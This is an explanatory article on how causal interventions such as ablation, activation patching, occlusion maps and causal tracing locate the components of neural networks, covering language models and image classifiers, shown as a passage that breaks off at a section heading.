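# How Causal Interventions Locate the Parts of a Neural Network That Perform a Task

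## Networks as graphs and what an intervention is

A trained neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers used in those steps (the weights), so no programmer decides which steps handle which task. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks divide up this work. One of its main methods is to run the network, change something inside it and measure how the output changes. If the change makes the network worse at one task, such as completing a sentence with the right name, this suggests that the task depends on the part that was changed.

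Much of this work concerns transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The components between input and output are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which are small networks of neurons that process each position separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is small, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block.

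### The network as a graph

To identify which parts of a network a task depends on, researchers first represent the network as a computational graph. Each node is a component, and a directed edge runs from one node to another if the second uses the output of the first. The numbers that a component outputs for a particular input are its activation.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) treats the graph's level of detail as a choice the researcher makes before any experiment. A coarse graph of GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks as its nodes. A finer graph has a node for each neuron, or a separate node for each head at every position in the text. More detail does not always make the graph easier to understand, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

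In a plain layered network the edges are easy to draw, since each layer reads only the one before it. A transformer works differently, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, supplied the description that most later work uses. Each position in the text has a running list of numbers, the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every component adds its output to it:

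stream after a layer = stream before it + the sum of what the layer's components output

Components only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier components. A head in layer 9 therefore reads the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as one term in the sum. Elhage and colleagues express the strength of such a link as "virtual weights", the product of the matrix the earlier layer writes with and the matrix the later layer reads with. They also show that the heads within a layer work independently and that their outputs add up, which justifies giving each head its own node.

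The drawback is a very dense graph, with edges from each component to nearly every later one. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small.

### Circuits

A circuit is a subgraph proposed to account for the network's behaviour on a chosen task. The idea comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The paper proposed that the network's basic units are features, meaning neurons or combinations of neurons that respond to something a person can name. It defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In one example, a neuron that detects cars has positive incoming weights for wheels in the lower part of its field of view and for windows in the upper part. Another circuit detects dog heads, with one pathway for heads that face left and one for heads that face right.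 The pathways inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way.

Olah and colleagues found these circuits mostly by looking at weights. They argued that such claims can be falsified, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights are edited. They also built curve detectors by setting all the weights by hand, and these behaved much like the originals.

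Work on language models kept the term "circuit" but changed what counts as a node. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, with whole components such as attention heads as the nodes. The paper notes that this definition is coarser than the earlier one, which used features. It is also easier to test, since an experimenter can switch off a head directly but has to find a feature first. But a head in the circuit may also do other jobs on other text.

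### Why intervene at all

An easier way to study a network is to observe it without intervening. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. The information may be a by-product of some other computation, or the probe may have picked up a second property that correlates with the first. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes how probes spread through research on language models in the late 2010s and how rarely researchers tested the resulting claims causally.

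Attention patterns, which show how strongly a head draws on each position, can lead to the same mistake. A head may attend heavily to the right word but contribute almost nothing to the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, one at a time in 2019. Most of the removals barely changed performance.

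The reasoning behind such experiments is counterfactual. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, which Mueller and colleagues take as their starting point, one event depends causally on another if it would have happened with the other and would not have happened without it. In medicine or economics the second half of that is hard to observe, because nobody can rerun a patient's life with one thing different. A network allows exactly that. The experimenter runs it on an input x, runs it again on the same x with one component z forced to a different value, and compares some measure m of the output:

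effect of z = m(x, with z at its usual value) − m(x, with z forced to the new value)

The two runs differ only in the change and what follows from it, so no hidden third factor can explain the difference. Mueller and colleagues trace the first experiments of this kind to 2017 and 2018, and their wider popularity to a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues that scored neurons and attention heads by their causal effect.

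What the difference means still depends on the new value.

### What to put in a component's place

Researchers cannot remove a component outright because later components need input from it. Instead, they ablate it, meaning they overwrite its activation with an uninformative value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the standard objection to using zero, the obvious choice: there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for the network.

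Suppose a head's output varies between 9 and 11 depending on the input, and later components have adapted to a value of about 10. Setting the output to zero removes the variation the experimenter cares about, but it also removes the constant 10, which may do far more damage. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs, here 10. As Wang and colleagues explain, this erases whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever stays constant. For a head that outputs names, it could erase the information about which name it is but keep the information that it is a name.

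The average may also be a value the network never produces. For example, if a head outputs −1 and +1 equally often, its mean output is 0, which later components never receive. Resampling avoids this by using the same component's activation on a different input, so the component really does produce the value. The combination of activations can still be unusual, because one component reflects one input while all the others reflect another. Researchers call an internal state off-distribution when it is unlike those that occur in ordinary use. If performance drops in an off-distribution state, the drop may only show that the intervention disrupted the network.

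### Activation patching

Resampling becomes precise when the experimenter chooses the other input carefully. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. The procedure requires two inputs that have the same number of tokens and differ in one respect. The clean input might be "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the corrupted input "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome".

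1. In the clean run, the experimenter gives the network the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the network gets the Colosseum prompt, and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the network gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the activation of one component with its stored value from the clean run. All later components then compute as usual from the altered state.

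If the third run yields "Paris", that one activation was enough to produce the difference in output between the two landmarks. The experimenter then repeats the third run for every other component of interest.

Outputs rarely switch completely from one answer to another, so the experiment needs a graded measure. The usual one is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". It equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, so a difference of 2 means that the network gives the first answer about seven times the probability of the second. A component that raises the logits of all city names equally doesn't change the difference. Probability is a less consistent measure, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value, as Heimersheim and Nanda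 (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

To make results comparable across prompts, Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patched run behaves like the corrupted run, and a score of 1 means it behaves like the clean run. If the clean logit difference is 4 and the corrupted one is −4, a patch that brings the difference to 2 has a score of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applies a version of the formula to a language model that is not a transformer, and notes that scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

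The formula can make a patch look half successful when it has merely broken the network. With the same clean and corrupted values, a patch that makes both cities equally likely gives a difference of 0 and a score of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda advise also checking each answer separately, to see whether "Paris" went up or "Rome" only came down.

Patching can find only components that respond differently to the two inputs. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts are both English sentences that ask for a location, so the components that recognise English or a request for a place do the same thing in both runs, and patching misses them. If the second input were an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, patching would instead pick out the components that register the language.

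Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, apply this to Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. Their prompts list sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant remarks and "bar" after complaints, and the model has to label a new sentence. For each position it can draw on, an attention head computes a key, which determines how much attention the position gets, and a value, which the head copies if it attends there. Gao and Gao first exchanged the two labels throughout the prompt. Moving only the values at the label tokens, in layers 21 to 29, from the altered prompt into the original one reproduced 86% of the change in the answer. Then they kept the labels and replaced one sentence with one of the opposite kind. This lowered the log-probability difference by 2.87, and the keys at the label tokens in the same layers accounted for 2.35 of that.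 As a control, they replaced a sentence with another of the same kind and length, and the answer moved by only 0.08. So the same tokens hold both the label and the kind of sentence it followed, and two different corruptions were needed to separate them.

### Nodes and edges

The patches so far act on a node, and every later component that reads the node receives the new value. An edge intervention changes the value for only one of those components. This is simple in the residual stream because the stream is a sum. The experimenter can subtract head A's clean output from the copy that component B reads and add A's corrupted output, while every other component reads the original stream. Wang and colleagues extended this to chosen routes through the network with a technique they called path patching.

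Heimersheim and Nanda describe two networks that patching whole nodes cannot tell apart. In the first, node A affects the output only through node B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B takes input from A and boosts or dampens the result. Patching the direct edge from A to the output can distinguish them, because only the second network has that edge.

### Noising and denoising

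The three runs above are an example of denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Noising does the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour is lost. Some papers call denoising "causal tracing" and noising "resample ablation". The two methods can give opposite results for the same component.

The smallest example has two components, a and b. Both are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. One network outputs min(a, b), the smaller of the two, which is 1 only if both are 1. Another outputs max(a, b), the larger, which is 1 if either is 1. A third outputs their average. All three networks output 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so their outputs on these inputs don't distinguish them.

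| Output | Noising a (a = 0, b = 1) | Denoising a (a = 1, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| min(a, b) | 0: all of the behaviour lost | 0: none restored |
| max(a, b) | 1: none lost | 1: all restored |
| (a + b) / 2 | 0.5: half lost | 0.5: half restored |

An experimenter who only denoises will report that a does nothing in the first network, and one who only noises will report the same about the second. Both are wrong. Noising asks whether a component is necessary while everything else is intact. Denoising asks whether it is sufficient while everything else is corrupted. These are separate questions, and only in the third network, where contributions simply add, does the answer to one settle the other. (The departure from simple addition has a formula of its own, the interaction effect.)

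Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with AND and OR gates. In a real transformer, they expect a later head that depends on an earlier one to behave like an AND gate, and heads that can substitute for one another to behave like an OR gate.

"Sufficient" also needs a careful reading, because denoising one late component can make everything before it look unnecessary. In another of their examples, an imaginary network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its stored activation comes from the clean run and already includes the head's contribution. The neuron could not have produced the answer without the head.

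In the max network, noising a and b together brings the output to 0, so intervening on several components at once can reveal effects that redundancy hides. But there are many combinations to test. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, not counting larger groups. Single removals can also show little for reasons other than redundancy. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao removed 288 heads one at a time, and no removal changed their measure by more than 0.12. Removing 24 of those heads together changed it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random ones. Many small contributions that add up could produce such results even if no head can substitute for another.

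### Keeping only the circuit

The largest joint intervention tests a whole proposed circuit. The experimenter replaces the activation of every component outside the circuit and lets the components inside compute as usual. Faithfulness is how well the circuit alone then reproduces the full network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measure it as the gap between the full network's average logit difference and the circuit's, so a small gap means a faithful circuit. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) applies the test beyond language, to a model of protein sequences, by setting everything outside a chosen subset of components to zero and checking whether the behaviour persists.

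Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient, so it can't show that the circuit is the only one. In the max network, a alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, and so is b alone, although the network computes both. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about a model with two identical circuits in parallel, where finding either one is enough to pass the test.

The replacement value matters even more here than for a single component, because the experimenter overwrites most of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the same circuit preserved 33% of a model's predictions when everything else was replaced with zeros, and 3% when it was replaced with resampled activations. Some components outside the circuit lower the correct answer's logit. Replacing them with zeros removes that effect and can raise the logit above its value in the intact model, so the higher figure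 isn't evidence in the circuit's favour.

Gao and Gao ran into a different problem. In Qwen3-4B, they kept 67 heads at the position where the model answers and replaced the output of every other head there with its average on ordinary text. On prompts with rare words as labels, the log-probability difference fell from 1.13 to −0.79. This drop wasn't evidence against the circuit, because keeping 67 random heads gave −0.83 and keeping none gave −0.82. The replacement values were so far from anything the heads output on these prompts that good and bad circuits scored about the same. When they instead resampled activations from matching prompts and kept a slightly larger set of 79 heads, the circuit retained 0.67 of the original 1.14, while a random set of about the same size retained 0.16.

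## Cat recognition: masking image regions and removing units

The simplest causal intervention changes a network's input and leaves its components alone. For example, an experimenter can cover part of a photograph and see how an image classifier's output changes. Many image classifiers are trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and give each class a score called a logit. ImageNet splits cats into narrower classes such as "tabby" and "tiger cat", but a single "cat" score is enough to explain the method.

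### Occlusion maps

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat". An occlusion map shows how much that answer depends on each part of the picture. To draw one, the experimenter

1. runs the classifier on the whole photograph and records the cat score;
2. covers a small square in one corner with plain grey, runs the classifier again and records the new score;
3. moves the square a little and repeats, until it has visited every position;
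4. subtracts each new score from the original one and colours each position by the size of the fall.

The invented numbers below are for a photograph with a cat left of centre and a dog on the right. The original photograph has a cat score of 9.0. Each cell gives the score with the square at that position, then the drop from 9.0.

| | Left | Centre left | Centre right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
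| Top | 8.9 (0.1) | 6.0 (3.0) | 8.8 (0.2) | 9.2 (−0.2) |
| Middle | 8.1 (0.9) | 3.5 (5.5) | 8.4 (0.6) | 10.1 (−1.1) |
| Bottom | 8.6 (0.4) | 7.2 (1.8) | 8.8 (0.2) | 9.3 (−0.3) |

Covering the cat's face lowers the "cat" score the most, from 9.0 to 3.5, a fall of 5.5. Covering the ears just above it causes the next largest fall, and covering the background barely changes the score. Covering the dog's head raises the score, because in this imaginary network the dog's features count against "cat".

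A map of probabilities can differ from a map of logits. If the cat logit is 6, the dog logit is 5 and all others are negligible, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.73. Covering the dog might lower the dog logit to 1 and leave the cat logit at 6. The probability of "cat" then rises to 0.99, although the evidence for a cat has not changed.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of images with a grey square to test whether a classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. The classifier was a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image, then slides further filters across the results. One of their three example photographs shows a Pomeranian, a small dog, with a ball. For most positions of the square, the top label stayed "Pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face but not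 the ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". That label is reasonable for what was still visible, so the network seems to have relied on the face to choose the dog over the ball.

The size of the square affects the map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, drew maps for the class "tiger cat" on a photograph of a cat and a dog, with squares 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide. They judged 35 pixels the best compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. In an image 224 pixels wide, a common size for these networks, a 10-pixel square hides 0.2% of the picture and may leave enough of the cat visible for the network to recognize it. A 90-pixel square hides 16%, so its effect can't be attributed to any one feature. In their maps, blue marks places where covering the image lowered the "tiger cat" score. Red marks places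 where covering it raised the score, and these may contain something the network confuses with the class.

Occlusion is also slow, because computing one value for every pixel of a 224-by-224 image takes about 50,000 runs of the network. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a much faster method based on gradients and found that its maps were very similar to those from occlusion.

Redundancy is a more basic limit. If either the face or the striped body is enough for the network to answer "cat", covering one at a time doesn't lower the score, and the map is blank over the whole animal. This is the max network of the previous section, with image regions in place of components. A complementary test is to keep one region and remove everything else. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) fix an area, say 10% of the image, and search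 for the smooth-edged region of that size that gives the highest class score when the rest of the image is blurred. They repeat the search for other areas and keep the smallest region that scores at least as high as the full image. For a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole. A dog's nose was often among the parts that were enough.

### From pixels to units

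Both kinds of map show which pixels matter, but not which components of the network use them. Two networks could have identical maps for the same photograph even if one recognized the face with a single cat-face detector and the other combined evidence from hundreds of weak detectors.

The next step is to mask the cat's face and record what changes inside the network. In a convolutional network, the component usually studied is a unit (also called a channel), which is one filter together with the map of its responses across the image. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of each photograph with a grey square and recorded the unit in layer 5, the last convolutional layer, that responded most strongly to the unmasked photograph. In the Pomeranian picture, this unit responded to the dog's face, and its activity dropped when the square covered the face.

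That drop shows what the unit responds to, but not whether the classifier's answer depends on it. In the other two photographs, the answer seemed not to depend much on the strongest unit. In one, that unit responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the other, which contained several objects, the strongest unit responded to people's faces, while the correct label depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this to the classifier's use of many units at once.

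To find out what depends on a unit, the experimenter has to remove it from the network while the photograph stays intact. Three imaginary units show why the result can differ from the recording, and why the replacement value matters again. Suppose the cat score is simply the sum of each unit's activation times a weight. (This is realistic only for a layer that feeds straight into the scores.)

| Unit | Activation, whole photo | Activation, face masked | Weight | Fall in cat score if set to 0 | Fall if set to its face-masked value |
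|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking the face changes unit C the most, but the cat score doesn't depend on C. Setting units to zero makes A look the most important, although most of A's output is unrelated to the face. Noising, which replaces a unit's activation with its value from the masked photograph, identifies B instead. Most studies of image classifiers have set units to zero, so their results concern a unit's whole contribution to a class, not its response to one feature.

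The recording step also needs a control, because a grey square has edges of its own and units that detect edges will respond to them. Zeiler and Fergus masked the left eye, the right eye or the nose in photographs of five dogs to test whether hiding the same part changed layer 5 in the same way from dog to dog. As a control, they masked random parts of the dogs. Their measure of disagreement between dogs was 0.07 to 0.08 for eyes and noses and 0.11 for random parts, so layer 5 responded to something specific to eyes and noses. By layer 7, close to the output, the difference had nearly disappeared.

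### The dispute over class-selective units

Some units respond almost only to one class. A standard index of this is

selectivity = (average activation on the preferred class − average on all others) / (sum of the two averages)

A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. This score alone does not show that the network needs the unit to recognise cats. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether more selective units matter more to a network by removing units and measuring accuracy over all classes. Selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such units could mislead.

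Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated this kind of experiment but also measured the effect on each class separately. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. They removed a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero. Removing one that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

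The two measures give different results because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that serves a handful of classes therefore barely changes overall accuracy, and the more selective the unit, the smaller the change. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding of Morcos and colleagues on overall accuracy, but they also found that removing more selective units caused larger losses in the class each removal hurt most.

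Looking at the worst-hit class can mislead, though. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class, and the largest of 365 noisy changes will look sizeable even if the removal had no particular effect. Their control addresses most of this concern. They rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new coordinate mixed many units, then set one coordinate to zero and rotated back. Removing such a mixture did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a real unit. The worst-hit classes also fit what the units detected, such as bedrooms for a unit that detects beds, and chance would not keep producing such matches.

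*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) reports the same split in AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19. In one layer of AlexNet, Kanda and colleagues picked out 597 selective units whose removal slightly lowered the network's overall loss, a measure of error. Removing one of these units typically made the network worse on the unit's own class and better on the others. The changes were well under a thousandth of a percent, and the test used only the five images per class that the networks recognised best. When Kanda and colleagues removed many units together, the networks that kept a mixture of selective and unselective units did best.

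So a unit can have little effect on the network's overall accuracy and still be important for one class. For a question about cats, the cat score is the right measure, because overall accuracy would not show whether a unit matters for that class.

Recognizing even one class usually depends on more than one unit. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose loss hurt a given class most. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing units at random had almost no effect. When they trained AlexNet with dropout, which randomly switches off units in the layer during training, every unit's largest effect on any class shrank because the information about each class was spread over more units. A small effect from removing one unit may therefore reflect how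 the network was trained more than what the unit responds to.

Fong and colleagues also applied their "smallest sufficient region" search to units. In one layer of GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, they looked for the smallest set of units that preserved the score for the correct class when they set the rest to zero. For one photograph, 25 of the 528 units were enough. Averaging the chosen sets over all photographs in a class revealed units specific to that class. This method is similar to the faithfulness test for circuits, but it covers only one layer and doesn't show how units in different layers connect. Showing those connections requires edge interventions, which researchers later used on vision transformers.

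### Missingness bias

When a network classifies a masked picture, it processes the grey or black square as part of the image. All the masking experiments assume that the square only removes content, but a picture with such a square in it is unlike almost anything in the network's training data.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) show that blacking out parts of an image can badly distort a network's answers. They blacked out many patches, each 16 pixels wide, in a photograph of a flatworm, making three versions that removed the most important regions, the least important regions and a random selection. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, misclassified all three (as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling"). The black squares make the picture look a bit like a crossword. When half of each image was blacked out at random in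 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the network's answers were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with only a quarter of the image removed, most of its new answers bore little relation to its original ones.

They call this missingness bias. A common measure of it compares how often the network gives each label on masked images and on whole ones:

bias = sum over classes of p(masked) × ln[ p(masked) / p(whole) ]

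where p is the share of images that get the label. If a network labels half of a set of whole scans "healthy" and half "tumor", and masking random regions changes the split to 90% and 10%, the bias is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2) = 0.37. (These figures are invented.) With no shift it would be 0.

A real network behaves much like this one. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly labels a brain scan "tumor". After they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, it labels the scan "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An occlusion study would lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the irrelevant parts were evidence of a tumour.

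This probably doesn't undermine the Pomeranian result much, because the photograph did contain a tennis ball, while "crossword puzzle" described the mask. A single square also looks less like a puzzle than scattered patches do. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) greyed out increasing amounts of each image and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over all the amounts. The average was 24% when they removed patches in random positions and 37% when they removed the most important patches first. Removing the important patches first did less harm because those patches tend to lie together, so the masked image looked less like a maze.

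The bias distorts the results more for methods that hide many regions at once, such as LIME. LIME hides random sets of regions, records the class score each time and fits a linear model to estimate how much each region contributes. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. The top-ranked regions for different colours overlapped hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. They then checked the rankings in the usual way, by removing the top-ranked regions and measuring how soon the label changed. Removing regions in a random order changed the label about as fast as following LIME's ranking. Any removal disturbed the network so much that the check could not distinguish a good explanation from a useless one. Gao and Gao's test with average activations failed in the same way.

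### Remedies and their limits

Changing the fill colour doesn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues tried the average colour of the data set, random colours and random noise, with much the same results as black. Blurring reduced the bias, but only because it hid less information. A person could still roughly guess the class of a fully blurred image.

Vision transformers allow a cleaner way to remove part of an image. A typical one cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches, turns each into a token with a code for its position and passes the tokens to its attention layers. These layers accept any number of tokens, so the experimenter can delete the tokens for the unwanted region without replacing them. Jain and colleagues found that when they deleted large parts of an image this way, a vision transformer gave the same label or a related one. It labelled the flatworm image "flatworm" or "sea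 slug". Part of the gain comes from the architecture, since the same transformer was also much less affected than ResNet-50 by blacked-out pixels.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, make a modern version of the occlusion map by deleting each of the 196 tokens in turn and recording the fall in the probability of the correct class. Human annotators had drawn a box around the object, and the researchers divide the largest fall outside the box by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the network relies mainly on something other than the object, which in some photographs was a watermark. The average ratio for "ping-pong ball" was 3.35 in a conventionally trained network, which is unsurprising for an object smaller than one patch. Badly drawn boxes can also raise the ratio. Masking the most influential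 token lowered the probability by only 0.06 on average, and masking the top 20 together lowered it by 0.20.

Token deletion has limits of its own:

- It works only for transformers, so it can't explain a convolutional network that someone already uses.
- It follows the patch grid. To remove an irregular shape, Jain and colleagues had to delete every patch the shape touched, which takes away some of the surroundings.
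- A token is either present or absent, which rules out methods that search for a mask by fading regions gradually.
- A transformer that always saw 196 tokens in training has never met an image with a gap. Kang and colleagues describe the shortened input as natural for the model, but the support for this is that the answers stay sensible, not that the input is familiar.

For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking, which runs the network on only the visible part of the image, as if the image had an irregular outline. At each layer that slides a filter across its input, the method fills a thin strip inside the hidden region with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filter doesn't meet a sharp edge. After the filter has run, the method keeps every output that depends on at least one visible value and marks the rest as hidden for the next layer.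 Near the end, where the network averages over all positions, the method averages over only the visible ones. With up to half the patches removed at random, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy. Averaged over all amounts of masking, its accuracy was 58%, compared with 24% for grey patches and 18% for black ones.

Layer masking also helps with a subtler problem, which is that a mask's shape can reveal what it hides. For example, a hole cut exactly along the outline of a pair of sunglasses has the shape of sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi masked the object in each image, then cut the mask into quarters and swapped them around, which hides the same area but destroys the outline. The gap in accuracy between the two versions was largest for layer masking, which suggests that it revealed the least through shape. The fill colour can also reveal information or mislead the network, which often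 mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse when the masks were black. The drawbacks of layer masking are that every layer needs a modified version, the strip along the mask's border still contains made-up values, and transformers remained more robust.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the masked region with something realistic. The picture then looks normal, but the model may restore what the experimenter removed, such as a dog's snout in Balasubramanian and Feizi's example. If a cat's face is masked and the rest of the cat is visible, the model will most likely paint in a cat's face. The cat score would then barely fall, and the map would wrongly mark the face as unimportant.

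Retraining takes the opposite approach and makes masked images familiar. Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, and the check on LIME's rankings worked again. But findings about the new network may not hold for the network under study.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct only its scores. They fit a linear formula that turns the scores for a masked image into scores that agree with the network's answer on the whole image. This takes little compute and reduced the bias on several medical data sets, often by more than retraining did. But the formula is fitted to reproduce the original answer even when the mask covers the tumour, so it could hide some real dependence along with the bias. With 1,000 classes, the full formula also has about a million adjustable numbers, and they warn that it may then fit its training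 examples too closely. Because the formula changes only the final scores, it doesn't help someone who masks a cat's face to see which units respond. Those units still receive the strange image, and overwriting their activations directly can create off-distribution states of another kind.

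## Factual recall: corrupting the prompt and restoring activations

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a method it called causal tracing to look for where GPT models recall facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter relative of GPT-2 Small, answers "Seattle". If an experimenter scrambles the words "Space Needle", the model no longer gives that answer. The experimenter then restores internal activations one at a time to see which ones carry enough information to bring "Seattle" back.

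### The source of the method

The idea of measuring how much of an effect passes through one component came from an earlier study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which borrowed it from statistics. Mediation analysis separates the routes by which a treatment acts. For example, a drug may help patients directly but also give them headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin has an effect of its own. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate step, like the aspirin in this example.

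After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. This change is the total effect, and two further experiments divide it up:

- For the indirect effect, the prompt keeps "nurse", but the experimenter sets one neuron to the value it has when the prompt says "man".
- For the direct effect, the prompt says "man", but the neuron keeps its "nurse" value.

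Measuring the indirect effect is the same as activation patching. In GPT-2 Small, on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as large an effect as changing all of them, partly because many of the other heads had the opposite effect.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues also measured the indirect effect, but they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead of a different word. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding. They added a random number to each entry for the subject's tokens, typically about three times as large as the normal variation between embeddings. The experiment otherwise followed the usual three runs of activation patching. The indirect effect is the rise in the probability of the right answer when one activation in the corrupted run is reset to its clean value. They averaged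 it over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, which leaves about 18.5 percentage points to recover.

| What they restored | Position | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole residual stream at layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers around layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 |
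| Attention outputs, best run of ten layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 |

The strong effect at the end of the prompt was expected because the model produces its answer at that position. The effect at the end of the subject was a new finding. A GPT model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Needle" can't depend on the later words "is in downtown", which determine what is being asked. If the model recalls facts at "Needle", they must be about the Space Needle in general.

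A restored residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have written at that position, so restoring it doesn't show which component produced the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the residual stream at one layer while freezing the MLP blocks at the same position at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs instead didn't produce this pattern. This suggests that the middle MLP blocks turn a representation of the subject's name into facts about the subject, and that higher layers carry the result. This experiment is better evidence than the table that the MLP blocks play a role, because it tests a route through the network as well as a location.

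Based on these results, they proposed that middle MLP blocks recall facts at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the facts to the end of the prompt. Individual facts don't always follow this pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first one, "Windows", which is enough to suggest Microsoft.

### Noise or swapped words

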